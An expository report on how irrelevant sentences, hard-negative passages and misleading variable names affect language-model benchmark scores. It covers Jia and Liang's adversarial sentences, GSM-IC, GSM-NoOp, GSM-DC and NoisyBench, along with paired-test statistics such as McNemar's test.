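# Distractors and misleading names in tests of language models

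## What distractors and misleading names are, and how their effect is measured

Distractors and misleading names make a task harder for a language model without changing the correct answer. A distractor is information added to the task, such as an extra sentence in a mathematics problem. A misleading name suggests something other than what the named thing is or does. Researchers use both to find out whether a model's test score depends on the content of the tasks or on cues that usually, but not always, accompany the right answer.

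A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word. It can answer questions and write programs. The prompt is the text that a user or tester gives the model. Some prompts contain only a question, while others also include instructions, documents or a solved example. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers.

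A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with known answers, and accuracy is the share of those tasks that a model gets right. GSM8K, for instance, contains grade-school word problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks that testers grade by running the model's code. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them.

### Four kinds of change

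Testers can add irrelevant information, give things misleading names, give them neutral names, or change the format or style of the text. These changes test for different weaknesses, and a result for one does not carry over to the others.

The simplest distractor is an irrelevant sentence. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds a sentence about the age of Claire's father to a problem about the ages of Jessica and Claire, without changing the answer, 24. Other distractors are chosen to be more misleading. *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses the question of which city the basketball player Julius Erving was born in. A biographical passage on Erving that omits his birthplace is a hard negative, meaning that it closely resembles relevant material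 but does not help to answer the question. A passage about a memorable game he played in Baltimore is a red herring, a distractor chosen because it points to a specific wrong answer.

Names matter most in program code, where programmers give every variable and function a name, called an identifier. If a tester replaces an identifier everywhere it occurs, the program usually runs as before. The exceptions include names that the program looks up while it is running and names that outside code relies on. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) exclude those cases and check that only the names have changed. With those cases excluded, consistent renaming is a meaning-preserving change, which is an edit that keeps the correct answer to a program or problem the same.

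If a function returns the largest number in a list, `find_minimum` is a misleading name for it, and `func0` is a neutral name because it gives no hint about what the function does. Shen and colleagues test models on code with its original names, with neutral names, and with misleading names taken from an unrelated program. Without the neutral names, the result would be hard to interpret, because replacing a helpful name with a misleading one removes a true hint and adds a false one, and either could lower accuracy. The change in accuracy from original to neutral names measures the effect of losing the true hint, and the change from neutral to misleading names measures the effect of adding the false one.

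Changes to format or style, such as altering the spacing of a prompt, rewording an instruction or writing a loop in another form, carry no misleading content. The properties they change, which do not affect the correct answer, are called surface features. Some style changes can also be distractors. The survey by Shen and colleagues counts dead code, meaning lines that have no effect on a program's result, as a style change, but dead code also adds information to the task, which makes it a distractor by the definition above.

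The word "distractor" has an older, different meaning in exam design. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, a primer for health and social research, uses it for the incorrect options that examiners add to attract students who do not know the answer. *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions*, a comparison of items in a specialty examination, counts such an option as functioning only if at least 5% of candidates select it. Many benchmarks for language models are multiple-choice tests, so both meanings appear in the literature. This report calls an incorrect choice in a multiple-choice question a "wrong option" and uses "distractor" only for added information.

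### The sentences of Jia and Liang

The best-known early experiment with distractors, Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), predates today's language models. It used SQuAD, a dataset in which a system reads a Wikipedia paragraph and answers a question by selecting a span of text from it. The best system at the time scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2 on F1, a 0-to-100 measure of word overlap between the given answer and the correct one.

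Their main method, AddSent, created a distracting sentence for each question in four steps. A program first altered the question, replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms and changing names and numbers to similar ones, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution. It then picked a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park" for this question. About 50 hand-written rules combined the altered question and fake answer into a statement. Paid online workers then corrected the grammar, and other workers removed sentences that were still ungrammatical or that contradicted the correct answer. The finished sentence went at the end of the paragraph. In one example, the correct answer to a question about the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII was John Elway. The added sentence described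 a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the system under test switched its answer to Jeff Dean.

Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Part of this fall occurred because AddSent tried up to five versions of its sentence on each system and kept the most damaging one. With a single approved sentence picked at random, the same sixteen systems averaged 46.6, a loss of almost 29 points. The F1 score of three people answering by majority vote fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with the randomly picked sentences.

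The wrong answers are stronger evidence than the drop in score that the added sentence misled the systems. For the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were spans taken from that sentence. If the longer paragraph had merely confused the systems, their errors would have been more widely scattered. Jia and Liang called the systems' weakness overstability, the failure to distinguish between similar-looking sentences with different meanings. They contrasted it with oversensitivity, in which a system's output changes in response to an edit that doesn't affect the meaning. Distractors mostly test for overstability, and changes of format or style mostly test for oversensitivity.

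The experimenters also retrained one system on paragraphs with added sentences, which raised its score on the original attack from 34.8 to 70.4. It scored only 39.2 when they used different fake answers and moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and a few familiar fake answers.

The sixteen systems were built for this one kind of task, and their scores are now only of historical interest, but the design has lasted. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) applied a related idea to questions that require several facts, and found that GPT-4, a leading general-purpose model of 2023, lost 14 F1 points when the prompt contained four misleading paragraphs.

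### The paired test

The basic method in this field is the paired test, which compares the same model's performance on the same items with and without one change. In a hypothetical example, a model solves 180 of 200 problems in their original form and 150 after a tester adds a distractor to each.

| | Altered: right | Altered: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: right | 142 | 38 | 180 |
| Clean: wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
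| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The drop is clean accuracy minus altered accuracy, here 90% − 75% = 15 percentage points. The relative drop is the drop divided by clean accuracy, which gives 15 / 90 = 16.7%. Some papers report the complement of the relative drop, which is altered accuracy divided by clean accuracy, or 83.3% here. Shi and colleagues call this "normalized accuracy".

The choice between the two measures can reverse a ranking. In Jia and Liang's experiment, a simple baseline system fell from 50.4 to 23.2, and a much better one, ReasoNet, fell from 81.1 to 39.4. ReasoNet lost more points (41.7 against 27.2) but a smaller share of its score (51.4% against 54.0%). Both figures are correct, so a claim that one model is "more robust" than another needs to come with the measure and the clean score.

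Whether a drop could be an accident is a separate matter, and for paired right-or-wrong results the usual tool is McNemar's test. It uses only the problems on which the two runs disagree. In the example 38 answers turned from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, and the statistic is

(38 − 8)² / (38 + 8) = 900 / 46 = 19.6.

The null hypothesis is that the alteration has no net effect on accuracy, meaning that an answer that changes is equally likely to change in either direction. Under this hypothesis, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*). A value from that distribution exceeds 3.84 only one time in twenty and reaches 19.6 about once in 100,000, so chance is a poor explanation for the 15 points.

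Pairing increases the test statistic here. A test that treated the two runs as unrelated samples, with the same totals of 180 and 150, would give a statistic of 15.6. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which uses McNemar's test to compare two models on Yiddish, explains that a paired test controls for the difficulty of the items. The pairs must be independent of one another, so twenty altered versions of a single problem do not count as twenty pairs.

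The chi-squared approximation becomes doubtful when few answers change. The software described in *evalci* (2026) switches to an exact binomial calculation below 25 changed answers. In a worked example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes 8 of 20 items and breaks 1. The exact calculation on those nine changes gives a probability of 0.039. Fagerland and colleagues consider the exact version too cautious and recommend a "mid-p" correction, which subtracts the probability of the precise result observed and lowers the figure to 0.021.

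### Answers that flip in both directions

A drop is a net figure, so very different patterns of change can produce the same drop. In the invented example, losing 30 correct answers and gaining none would also give a drop of 15 points, as would losing 50 and gaining 20. McNemar's statistic would be 30 in the first case and 12.9 in the second. If 20 answers flipped each way, the drop and the statistic would both be zero, even though the alteration had changed the outcome on a fifth of the problems.

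Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) described this in real models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. When models were compressed to take up less memory, accuracy barely moved, but many individual answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports a net difference of 0.58 points between two compression methods, with 9.12% of answers going from right to wrong and 8.54% from wrong to right. The same arithmetic applies to distractors, so a drop near zero shows only that gains and losses balanced, not that the model ignored the change.

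Some flips are not caused by the alteration. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran a 4-billion-parameter model on 3,380 benchmark items with deliberate randomness turned off. Restarting the unchanged system flipped 1.38% of the graded outcomes, and sending the same requests in another order flipped 1.72%. The cause is rounding in the arithmetic, which depends on the other requests the computer is processing at the same time. These rates come from one small model on one machine, and a model that samples its answers at random may well vary more.

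The remedy is to run the clean version twice and use the disagreement between the two runs as a baseline. Comparing a result with this baseline can make the effect look much smaller. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) applied this control to the order of options in multiple-choice questions and found that reordering changed closed models' answers about as often as repeating the same question did. Only one model, gpt-6-luna, changed its answers clearly more often when the options were reordered.

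### Scores near zero or near 100%

The clean score also limits the drop that a paired test can detect. A model that solves 6 of 200 clean problems can drop by at most 3 percentage points, however badly the distractor affects it, which is called a floor effect. Using the relative drop does not solve this, because it varies too much at such low scores. Going from 4 solved problems to 2, for example, is a relative drop of 50% based on only two problems. In a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is near 25%, the score expected from guessing.

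A ceiling effect arises when the problems are so easy for a model that it solves nearly all of them with or without the distractor. If a model solves 198 of 200 problems in their clean form and 197 in their altered form, it may be immune to the distractor, but the result is equally compatible with a distractor that would make it fail many harder problems. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* makes a similar point about reordered options: an accurate model has little room to change its answers. A tiny drop on a saturated benchmark is therefore weak evidence of robustness. A stricter score can restore some sensitivity. The "macro accuracy" of Shi and colleagues counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every altered version of it, so occasional failures lower the score more than they would lower an average.

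Testers sometimes try to avoid the floor by keeping only the problems that a model solved in the clean run, but this biases the measured drop upward. In the invented example, it would leave 180 problems, with a clean accuracy of 100% and an altered accuracy of 142 / 180, or 78.9%. The drop would be 21.1 points instead of 15, because the 8 gains are no longer counted and any answer that changes through rerun noise can only count as a loss. Shi and colleagues used a milder filter, keeping problems that at least one of several prompting methods could solve. With the older OpenAI model Codex, clean accuracy on those problems still ranged from 44% to 95%, depending on the method.

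## Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

School word problems suit experiments with distractors because the answer is a single number, a tester can add a sentence without rewriting the rest, and the tester can often tell from a wrong answer which number the model misused. Most experimenters start from GSM8K, whose problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

### One added sentence

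In 2023 Shi and colleagues built GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context) from 100 GSM8K problems that take two to seven steps to solve. They inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question in each problem. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three fairground rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets. She needs 13 tickets in total, so she has to buy 8 more. The added sentence varies in three properties, and in each it can stay close to this story or depart from it.

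| Property | Close to the problem | Far from the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | how far someone rides to the bus station | someone's shoe size |
| Person | Jeanne's neighbor | Ada |
| Number | 7 | 5000 |

A number counts as close if it is between one tenth and ten times some number in the problem or its solution. The three choices are independent, so there are eight kinds of sentence, from "Jeanne's neighbor rides 7 kilometers to the bus station every day" to "The shoe size of Ada is 5000". The full set contains 58,052 problems. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and left the answers unchanged. But in the version of Jeanne's problem printed in their paper, the neighbor rides 8 kilometers, which is also the correct answer, so a model that copied the distractor's number would get the item right.

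The tests used two OpenAI models from 2022, mainly Codex, on a random sample of 4,000 problems, with several prompting methods. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt includes an example problem with a step-by-step solution. In least-to-most prompting, the example solution first splits the problem into smaller questions. In program prompting, the example solution is a short Python program, and a computer runs the program the model writes in reply. The fourth method has no example and only adds the phrase "Let's think step by step". Codex's accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

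| Prompting method | Clean | With a distractor | Base problems solved in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 6.0 |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 18.0 |
| Program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 5.0 |
| Step by step, no example | 44.0 | 29.0 | 1.0 |

The last column shows how few problems were solved no matter which sentence was added. Codex failed on at least one version of nearly every problem, whereas a model could also fail on a quarter of the altered items by failing on every version of the same quarter of the base problems.

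Irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy most when they were on the problem's topic. With chain-of-thought prompting, Codex solved 63.1% of the problems with an on-topic sentence and 80.7% of those with an off-topic one. Accuracy was 68.3% when the sentence mentioned someone connected with the problem, such as a character's neighbor, and 76.6% when it did not. The size of the number in the sentence mattered less, with accuracy of 70.2% for numbers close to those in the problem and 74.6% for distant ones.

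A distractor can lead a model to a wrong answer even when the model does not use the irrelevant number. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts Maria two months, so a year's supply is six bars, or $48. The distractor is a sentence about a neighbor who buys shampoo every 10 months. With least-to-most prompting, the model took 10 months as the interval between soap purchases and answered $960. With chain-of-thought prompting, it never used the 10, but it multiplied $8 by 12, as if Maria needed a new bar every month, and answered $96.

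### Early remedies

Shi and colleagues also tried three remedies that required no retraining. When they told Codex to feel free to ignore irrelevant information, its accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting rose from 72.4% to 77.8%. When they added a distractor to the example problem but not to its solution, accuracy rose to 76.8%. Neither change made much difference on ordinary GSM8K problems. The most effective remedy was self-consistency, in which the model answers the same problem 20 times, with some randomness, and the most frequent answer is used. Accuracy was then 88.1% with chain-of-thought prompting and 93.4% with least-to-most prompting.

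Even with the best combination, Codex solved every altered version of only 45% of the base problems. Yet at least one of its 20 attempts was correct for 99.7% of the altered problems, so it was able to solve nearly all of them, but not reliably.

Replacing the single two-step example in the prompt with four examples, some of them longer, raised accuracy on clean GSM8K problems from 60.3% to 66.3%, but lowered it from 70.8% to 69.4% on GSM-IC problems with more than two steps. Shi and colleagues took the drop as a sign of overfitting to the examples.

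Another approach is to delete the distractor before the model begins to solve the problem. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) argued that distractors cause trouble because attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the parts of a prompt when it produces the next word, gives some weight to irrelevant parts. Their method first has the model extract the question and only the related and useful text from the prompt. The model then answers from this rewritten version without receiving the original.

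In one GSM-IC problem, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, and Mary has three times as many and then adds 10, so Mary has 25. The distractor states that Max has 1000 more books than Mary. LLaMA-2-70B-chat, a 2023 Meta model, used the 1000 in an equation and answered 328. After rewriting the problem without Max's books, it answered 25. Over the whole test, the rewriting step raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% on problems with on-topic distractors, and by about 12 points on problems with randomly chosen ones. Instructing this model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently improve its accuracy, although the instruction had helped Codex.

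Weston and Sukhbaatar acknowledge that if the method's first step deletes something necessary, the second cannot recover it. Keeping the original prompt alongside the rewritten one avoids that loss but brings the distractor back. When they tested that variant on factual questions to which the user had added an opinion, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 74.5%. All these scores come from models of 2022 and 2023 and are a poor guide to current ones.

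### The kiwi problem

The most widely discussed experiment of this kind is in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a group mostly at Apple. The group turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates in which a program can replace the names and numbers, generated 50 versions of each problem, and tested 25 models. For a further set, GSM-NoOp, they added a statement to the templates that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The name comes from "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

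In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double the number he picked on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has. He picks 2 × 44 = 88 on Sunday, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and the much smaller Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis from Sunday's 88 and answered 185.

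GSM-NoOp consists of GSM-Symbolic with statements added, so the matched comparison is between these two. The table gives average accuracy in percent, and the drops are calculated from those figures.

| Model | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp | Drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 | 78% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 | 66% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 | 75% |
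| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 | 34% |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 | 17% |
| Gemma2b | 8.2 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 43% |

The most quoted figure from this experiment is a drop of "up to 65%". This was the largest drop in the study, by Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and it apparently means percentage points below the model's score of 83.7% on the original GSM8K test. The strongest model lost 15 points, and the weakest lost only 3.5 because its original score was already low.

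Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current language models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning, which they define as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and instead try to reproduce solution steps from their training data. On this account, a model subtracts the small kiwis because many training problems mention a smaller group that the solver has to subtract. They observed similar behaviour in other problems, such as multiplying whenever a discount was mentioned.

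They also tried to help the models by putting eight solved examples in the prompt. In one condition, the examples were versions of the same problem without the added statement, so the model only had to follow the same steps with new numbers. This hardly changed the score for most of the models they show, although a few weaker models did much better. In another condition, the examples were other GSM-NoOp problems with solutions that ignored the added statement. Llama-3-8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. By contrast, Shi and colleagues improved results with a single example containing a distractor.

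The wrong answers fit the account that models copy solution steps, but other results from the same study fit it less well. Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems harder by adding one or two clauses that do affect the answer. With two extra clauses, Phi-3-mini's score fell from 80.7% to 37.5%, as might be expected of a model that depends on familiar patterns, but o1-preview scored 94.0%, slightly above its 92.7% on the ordinary versions. A general account of language models has to explain why o1-preview can handle extra relevant steps but still makes mistakes when a problem includes an irrelevant remark.

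### A retest with audited clauses

The models may have treated the remark as relevant because people seldom mention a detail for no reason. Independent testers examined this explanation in 2026 with the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024 and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had released the GSM-Symbolic problems but not GSM-NoOp, so the testers rebuilt GSM-NoOp. They took ten versions of each of the 100 templates and had Claude Opus 4.6 write an irrelevant but plausible statement for each problem. After they discarded malformed problems, 945 remained.

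They then had another company's model, GPT-5.5, classify each statement as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. It classified only 117 of the 945 (12.4%) as truly irrelevant. These included a discount for buyers of at least 50 anchors, in a problem about a smaller purchase. It rejected a remark that officials had later reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which would change his total.

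On the unfiltered set, the drops were close to those of 2024. On the 117 audited problems, they were between 0 and 2 percentage points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o's result is the most informative because Mirzadeh and colleagues had measured a drop of almost 32 points for it. Progress in models between 2024 and 2026 can't explain why this older model's drop was so small on the audited problems, so the content of the statements must account for most of the difference.

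The retest also has limits. A score near 95% on 117 problems has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the test could miss a drop of a few points, but not a drop of 30 points. Its items may be easier than Apple's. A statement that misleads one language model is more likely to seem relevant to another, so the audit may have removed some difficult distractors along with the ambiguous ones. Claude Opus also audited the set and passed 36% of the statements. The two auditors agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but the drops were indistinguishable from zero under either audit.

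No one can check how many of the original statements were ambiguous while GSM-NoOp remains unpublished. Some of the examples that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed are more ambiguous than others. A reader could conceivably suppose that the five small kiwis should not count. o1-preview's answer to a problem about Liam, who buys school supplies for 24 × $6.75 + 10 × $11 + $19 = $291, is harder to excuse. The question is what he should pay now, but the problem includes the irrelevant fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The model took 10% off and answered $261.90. Ambiguity therefore probably explains a large part of the GSM-NoOp drops, but some of the errors were plain mistakes.

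### Changed names and numbers

A separate dispute concerns the main GSM-Symbolic test, in which only names and numbers change. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that nearly all their models did worse on the new versions than on the original 100 problems, and suggested that some of the originals were in the training data. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the 25 models, all of them open-weight (anyone can download and run them). It did not test the added clauses, so its results neither support nor undermine GSM-NoOp.

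Their objection is that 50 versions of one problem are not independent of one another, so they used a statistical model that gives every template its own level of difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = aᵢ + b·v

Here p is the probability of a correct answer to a problem from template i, aᵢ measures how easy that template is for the language model, and v is 0 for the original problem and 1 for a new version. The quantity of interest, b, is the general effect of changing names and numbers. Its uncertainty was measured by estimating it again on each of 2,000 random resamples of the templates. Before any correction for testing 20 models, b differed significantly from zero for only 8 of them.

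They also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in each question. The kiwi problem has 44 and 58, whose logarithms add up to 3.41. With 144 and 158 instead, the sum would be 4.36. When they added this measure to the equation, the effect of changing names and numbers was no longer statistically significant for four of the eight models. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the effect disappeared when the model wrote a program and left the arithmetic to a computer, which suggests that the model could set up the calculation but made mistakes in carrying it out.

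Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged from the number of digits in the answers that the range of numbers did not grow significantly. They had also replied to an earlier statistical critique, conceding that the differences they reported would not be significant under its assumptions but arguing that extensive testing would add little to their main point.

A non-significant result does not prove that a model is unaffected, especially with only 100 templates. The models that Długosz and colleagues tested were also old and small, with fewer than 30 billion parameters each (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). The drops on GSM-NoOp are much larger, and the doubt about them concerns what the added statements mean, not statistical significance. GPT-4o's fall from 94.9% to 63.1% is about six standard errors, even if each of the 100 templates counts as a single observation.

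### Many distractors at once

A program that generates a problem from scratch can avoid that doubt, because it records exactly which quantities the answer depends on. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this approach to build GSM-DC in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* Each problem begins as a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node stands for a quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means the second quantity is calculated from the first.

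In one of their examples, the nodes are numbers of supermarkets of various brands in various districts:

- Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets.
- Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets, so 3 + 1 = 4.
- Arts Campus has 4 times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets, so 4 × 4 = 16.

The problem is to find the number of Meat Markets. The benchmark keeps numbers small by using only the remainder after division by 5, so 16 becomes 1. These three quantities form the solution path.

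The generator then adds distractor nodes outside this path. Some have a fixed value, such as 4 T&T Supermarkets on Engineering Campus. Others depend on relevant quantities, such as the number of Seafood Supermarkets, which is the sum of the three quantities on the path. Arrows can run from the path to a distractor but never back, so no distractor affects the answer. Finally, a template turns every node into a sentence, and the program shuffles the irrelevant sentences among the relevant ones.

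A second program checks the model's working and gives three all-or-nothing scores. Step accuracy requires every equation to be correct and to use only quantities the model has already defined. Path accuracy requires all the necessary dependencies and no irrelevant quantities, whether or not the arithmetic is right. Answer accuracy depends only on the final number. The separate scores distinguish a model that used the wrong quantities from one that used the right ones but miscalculated.

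Yang, Huang and colleagues gave six models problems with 1 to 15 distractors, 100 problems for each setting. On problems with a five-step solution, step accuracy, a strict score for the working, fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen for Grok-3-Beta, a model from xAI. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model of 2025, it fell from 26% to 2%. The drops were smaller on shorter problems, and answer accuracy fell less than step accuracy. Adding distractors also makes a problem longer, so the comparison does not separate the effect of length from that of irrelevance.

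Yang and colleagues modelled the error rate as proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta they estimated δ at about 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step ones. The second value does not match their step accuracies. It implies that going from 1 distractor to 15 would multiply the error rate by 15^0.49, or about 3.8, but the error rate rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4. Yang and colleagues may well be right that distractors do more harm in longer problems, but their formula does not reliably predict how much.

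### Training on distractors

The generator can also produce training data. Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.2-1B, a very small Meta model, on sets of 30,000 problems with different numbers of distractors. The training problems had up to 15 steps, and the test included problems with 16 to 22 steps. The table gives step accuracy in percent.

| Distractors in training | Test without distractors, up to 15 steps | Test with distractors, up to 15 steps | Test with distractors, 16–22 steps |
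|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 13.2 |
| Few | 67.3 | 64.8 | 6.9 |
| Moderate number | 69.4 | 65.8 | 7.2 |
| Many | 82.3 | 78.0 | 18.6 |
| Mixture | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.3 |

When a model was trained without distractors, adding them to the shorter problems lowered its score by 46 points. Training with many distractors reduced the drop to about 4 points without lowering the score on clean problems. Training with only a few nearly closed the gap between clean and altered problems, but partly by lowering the clean score, and on the longest problems the model did worse than one trained with no distractors. Measuring robustness only relative to the clean score would hide that loss.

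A search procedure used during answering improved results further. The model generated several candidate next steps, a second model scored each partial solution, and the search continued only from the best ones. For the model trained with many distractors, the search raised step accuracy on the longest problems from 18.6% to 24.2%.

The same generator produced the training and test problems, using the same sentence templates and kinds of irrelevant quantity. Jia and Liang's retrained system had performed well on familiar added sentences but badly on slightly different ones, and the model in this experiment might do the same. Only a test on differently written distractors, such as the remark about small kiwis, could show that the model had learned to judge relevance in general.

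### Distractors by type, and the price of longer working

GSM-DC varies the number of distractors. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, varied the kind instead, in 3,685 problems in Bangla. They started from the Bangla versions of two sets of school problems, MGSM and MSVAMP, and added three kinds of distractor. Suppose that Rina has 18 mangoes and gives away 10 (an invented example):

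- A related-entity distractor gives the same kind of quantity for someone else: Rina's cousin has 12 mangoes.
- An orthogonal-attribute distractor gives a different property of the same objects: each mango weighs 200 grams.
- A null-effect event changes nothing in the end: Rina planned to buy 5 more mangoes but did not.

The answer is 8 in every case. GPT-4.1 checked that the answers had not changed, and then a native speaker with mathematical training reviewed the problems. The altered problems contain 2.7 distractors on average, compared with one in GSM-IC.

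Related-entity distractors were the hardest, with error rates from 46% to 94% across the groups of models tested. Error rates ranged from 24% to 81% for orthogonal attributes and from 27% to 86% for null-effect events. These figures include problems that the models would have failed without the distractor, so they rank the three kinds but don't show how much each one raises the error rate. The ranking agrees with the GSM-IC result that an irrelevant sentence causes more errors when it resembles the rest of the problem.

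The models were open-weight and small by current standards, with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Among those without special training in reasoning, Qwen 2.5 3B had the largest drop, 40.7 points, from 53.7% to 13.0% on MSVAMP. The smallest drop was 3.2 points, but that model had solved only 26.4% of the clean problems. Two reasoning models, Qwen 3 4B and Qwen 3 8B, lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points.

The reasoning models achieved this with much longer answers. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 with Gemma 3 12B, the strongest of the ordinary models. Length is the average number of tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, over both clean and altered problems. The third row shows Gemma after training in a different way of answering.

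| Model | MGSM, clean → altered | MSVAMP, clean → altered | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8 → 54.3 | 72.3 → 48.7 | 599 |
| Qwen 3 8B (reasoning) | 88.0 → 70.5 | 81.1 → 66.9 | 3,128 |
| Gemma 3 12B, writing graphs | 78.4 → 64.0 | 78.8 → 66.8 | 359 |

Distractors lengthened the reasoning model's answers. On MSVAMP, the average rose from 1,802 tokens for clean problems to 3,534 for altered ones, so accuracy alone understates the distractors' effect. A limit of 7,168 tokens may also have cut off some of the longest answers. Gemma and Qwen differ in much more than their training in reasoning, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

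Al Nazi and colleagues propose a method in which the model produces a graph of the quantities in the problem instead of a prose solution. The model marks each quantity as relevant or as a distractor, and an ordinary program does the calculation. They trained Gemma on about 6,000 problems with no added distractors. On the altered problems, the trained model came close to the reasoning model's accuracy with about a ninth of the tokens.

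Most of the improvement in robustness seems to come from the graph format, which requires the model to label each quantity as relevant or irrelevant, rather than from training. When Gemma wrote graphs without any special training, its drops were 12.7 and 13.1 points, compared with 22.5 and 23.6 for ordinary step-by-step answers. Training left the drops almost the same size, at 14.4 and 12.0 points, and mainly raised the scores on both clean and altered problems. The model still misjudged the relevance of many quantities.

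## Irrelevant documents, chat history, rules and images

In ordinary use, a language model often receives much more irrelevant material than one extra sentence. A search may return pages that do not contain the answer, and a conversation may cover several unrelated subjects before the user asks a question. The measured harm from such material varies widely between experiments. On a benchmark from January 2026, a leading model's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0. In a logic test from later that year, several small models handled 128 irrelevant rules without an error. The tests differ in many ways, including how closely the added material resembles what the model needs.

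### NoisyBench

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) builds the January benchmark, NoisyBench, from eleven existing datasets. In three, the model answers questions from documents (SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique). Three test reasoning, with logic puzzles (BBEH-Mini), competition mathematics (AIME25) and advanced science (GPQA-Diamond). Three more are multiple-choice tests of what the paper calls alignment. Two test whether a model claims to be self-aware or to want to survive, and the third, BBQ, tests for social stereotypes. In the last two, both from TauBench, the model acts as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline.

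Each of the 2,766 items comes in four versions:

- The clean version has no distractor.
- The random-document version begins with unrelated encyclopedia passages. A physics question about energy levels, for instance, follows passages on religion in Thailand and on a fictional detective.
- The random-chat version begins with unrelated conversations between people and a chatbot.
- The hard-negative version begins with text on the subject of the question. The document datasets already had such texts. For the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model of 2025, wrote a long passage in the style of each question, with instructions not to change the answer.

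Most of the distractors are longer than 12,000 tokens, but those for AIME25 are much shorter. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the seven models tested, and these are some of its scores.

| Dataset | Clean | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Musique | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| SealQA | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| BBEH-Mini | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
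| AIME25 | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Survival instinct | 84.4 | 79.3 | 53.7 | 82.5 |
| BBQ | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| Average of all eleven | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |

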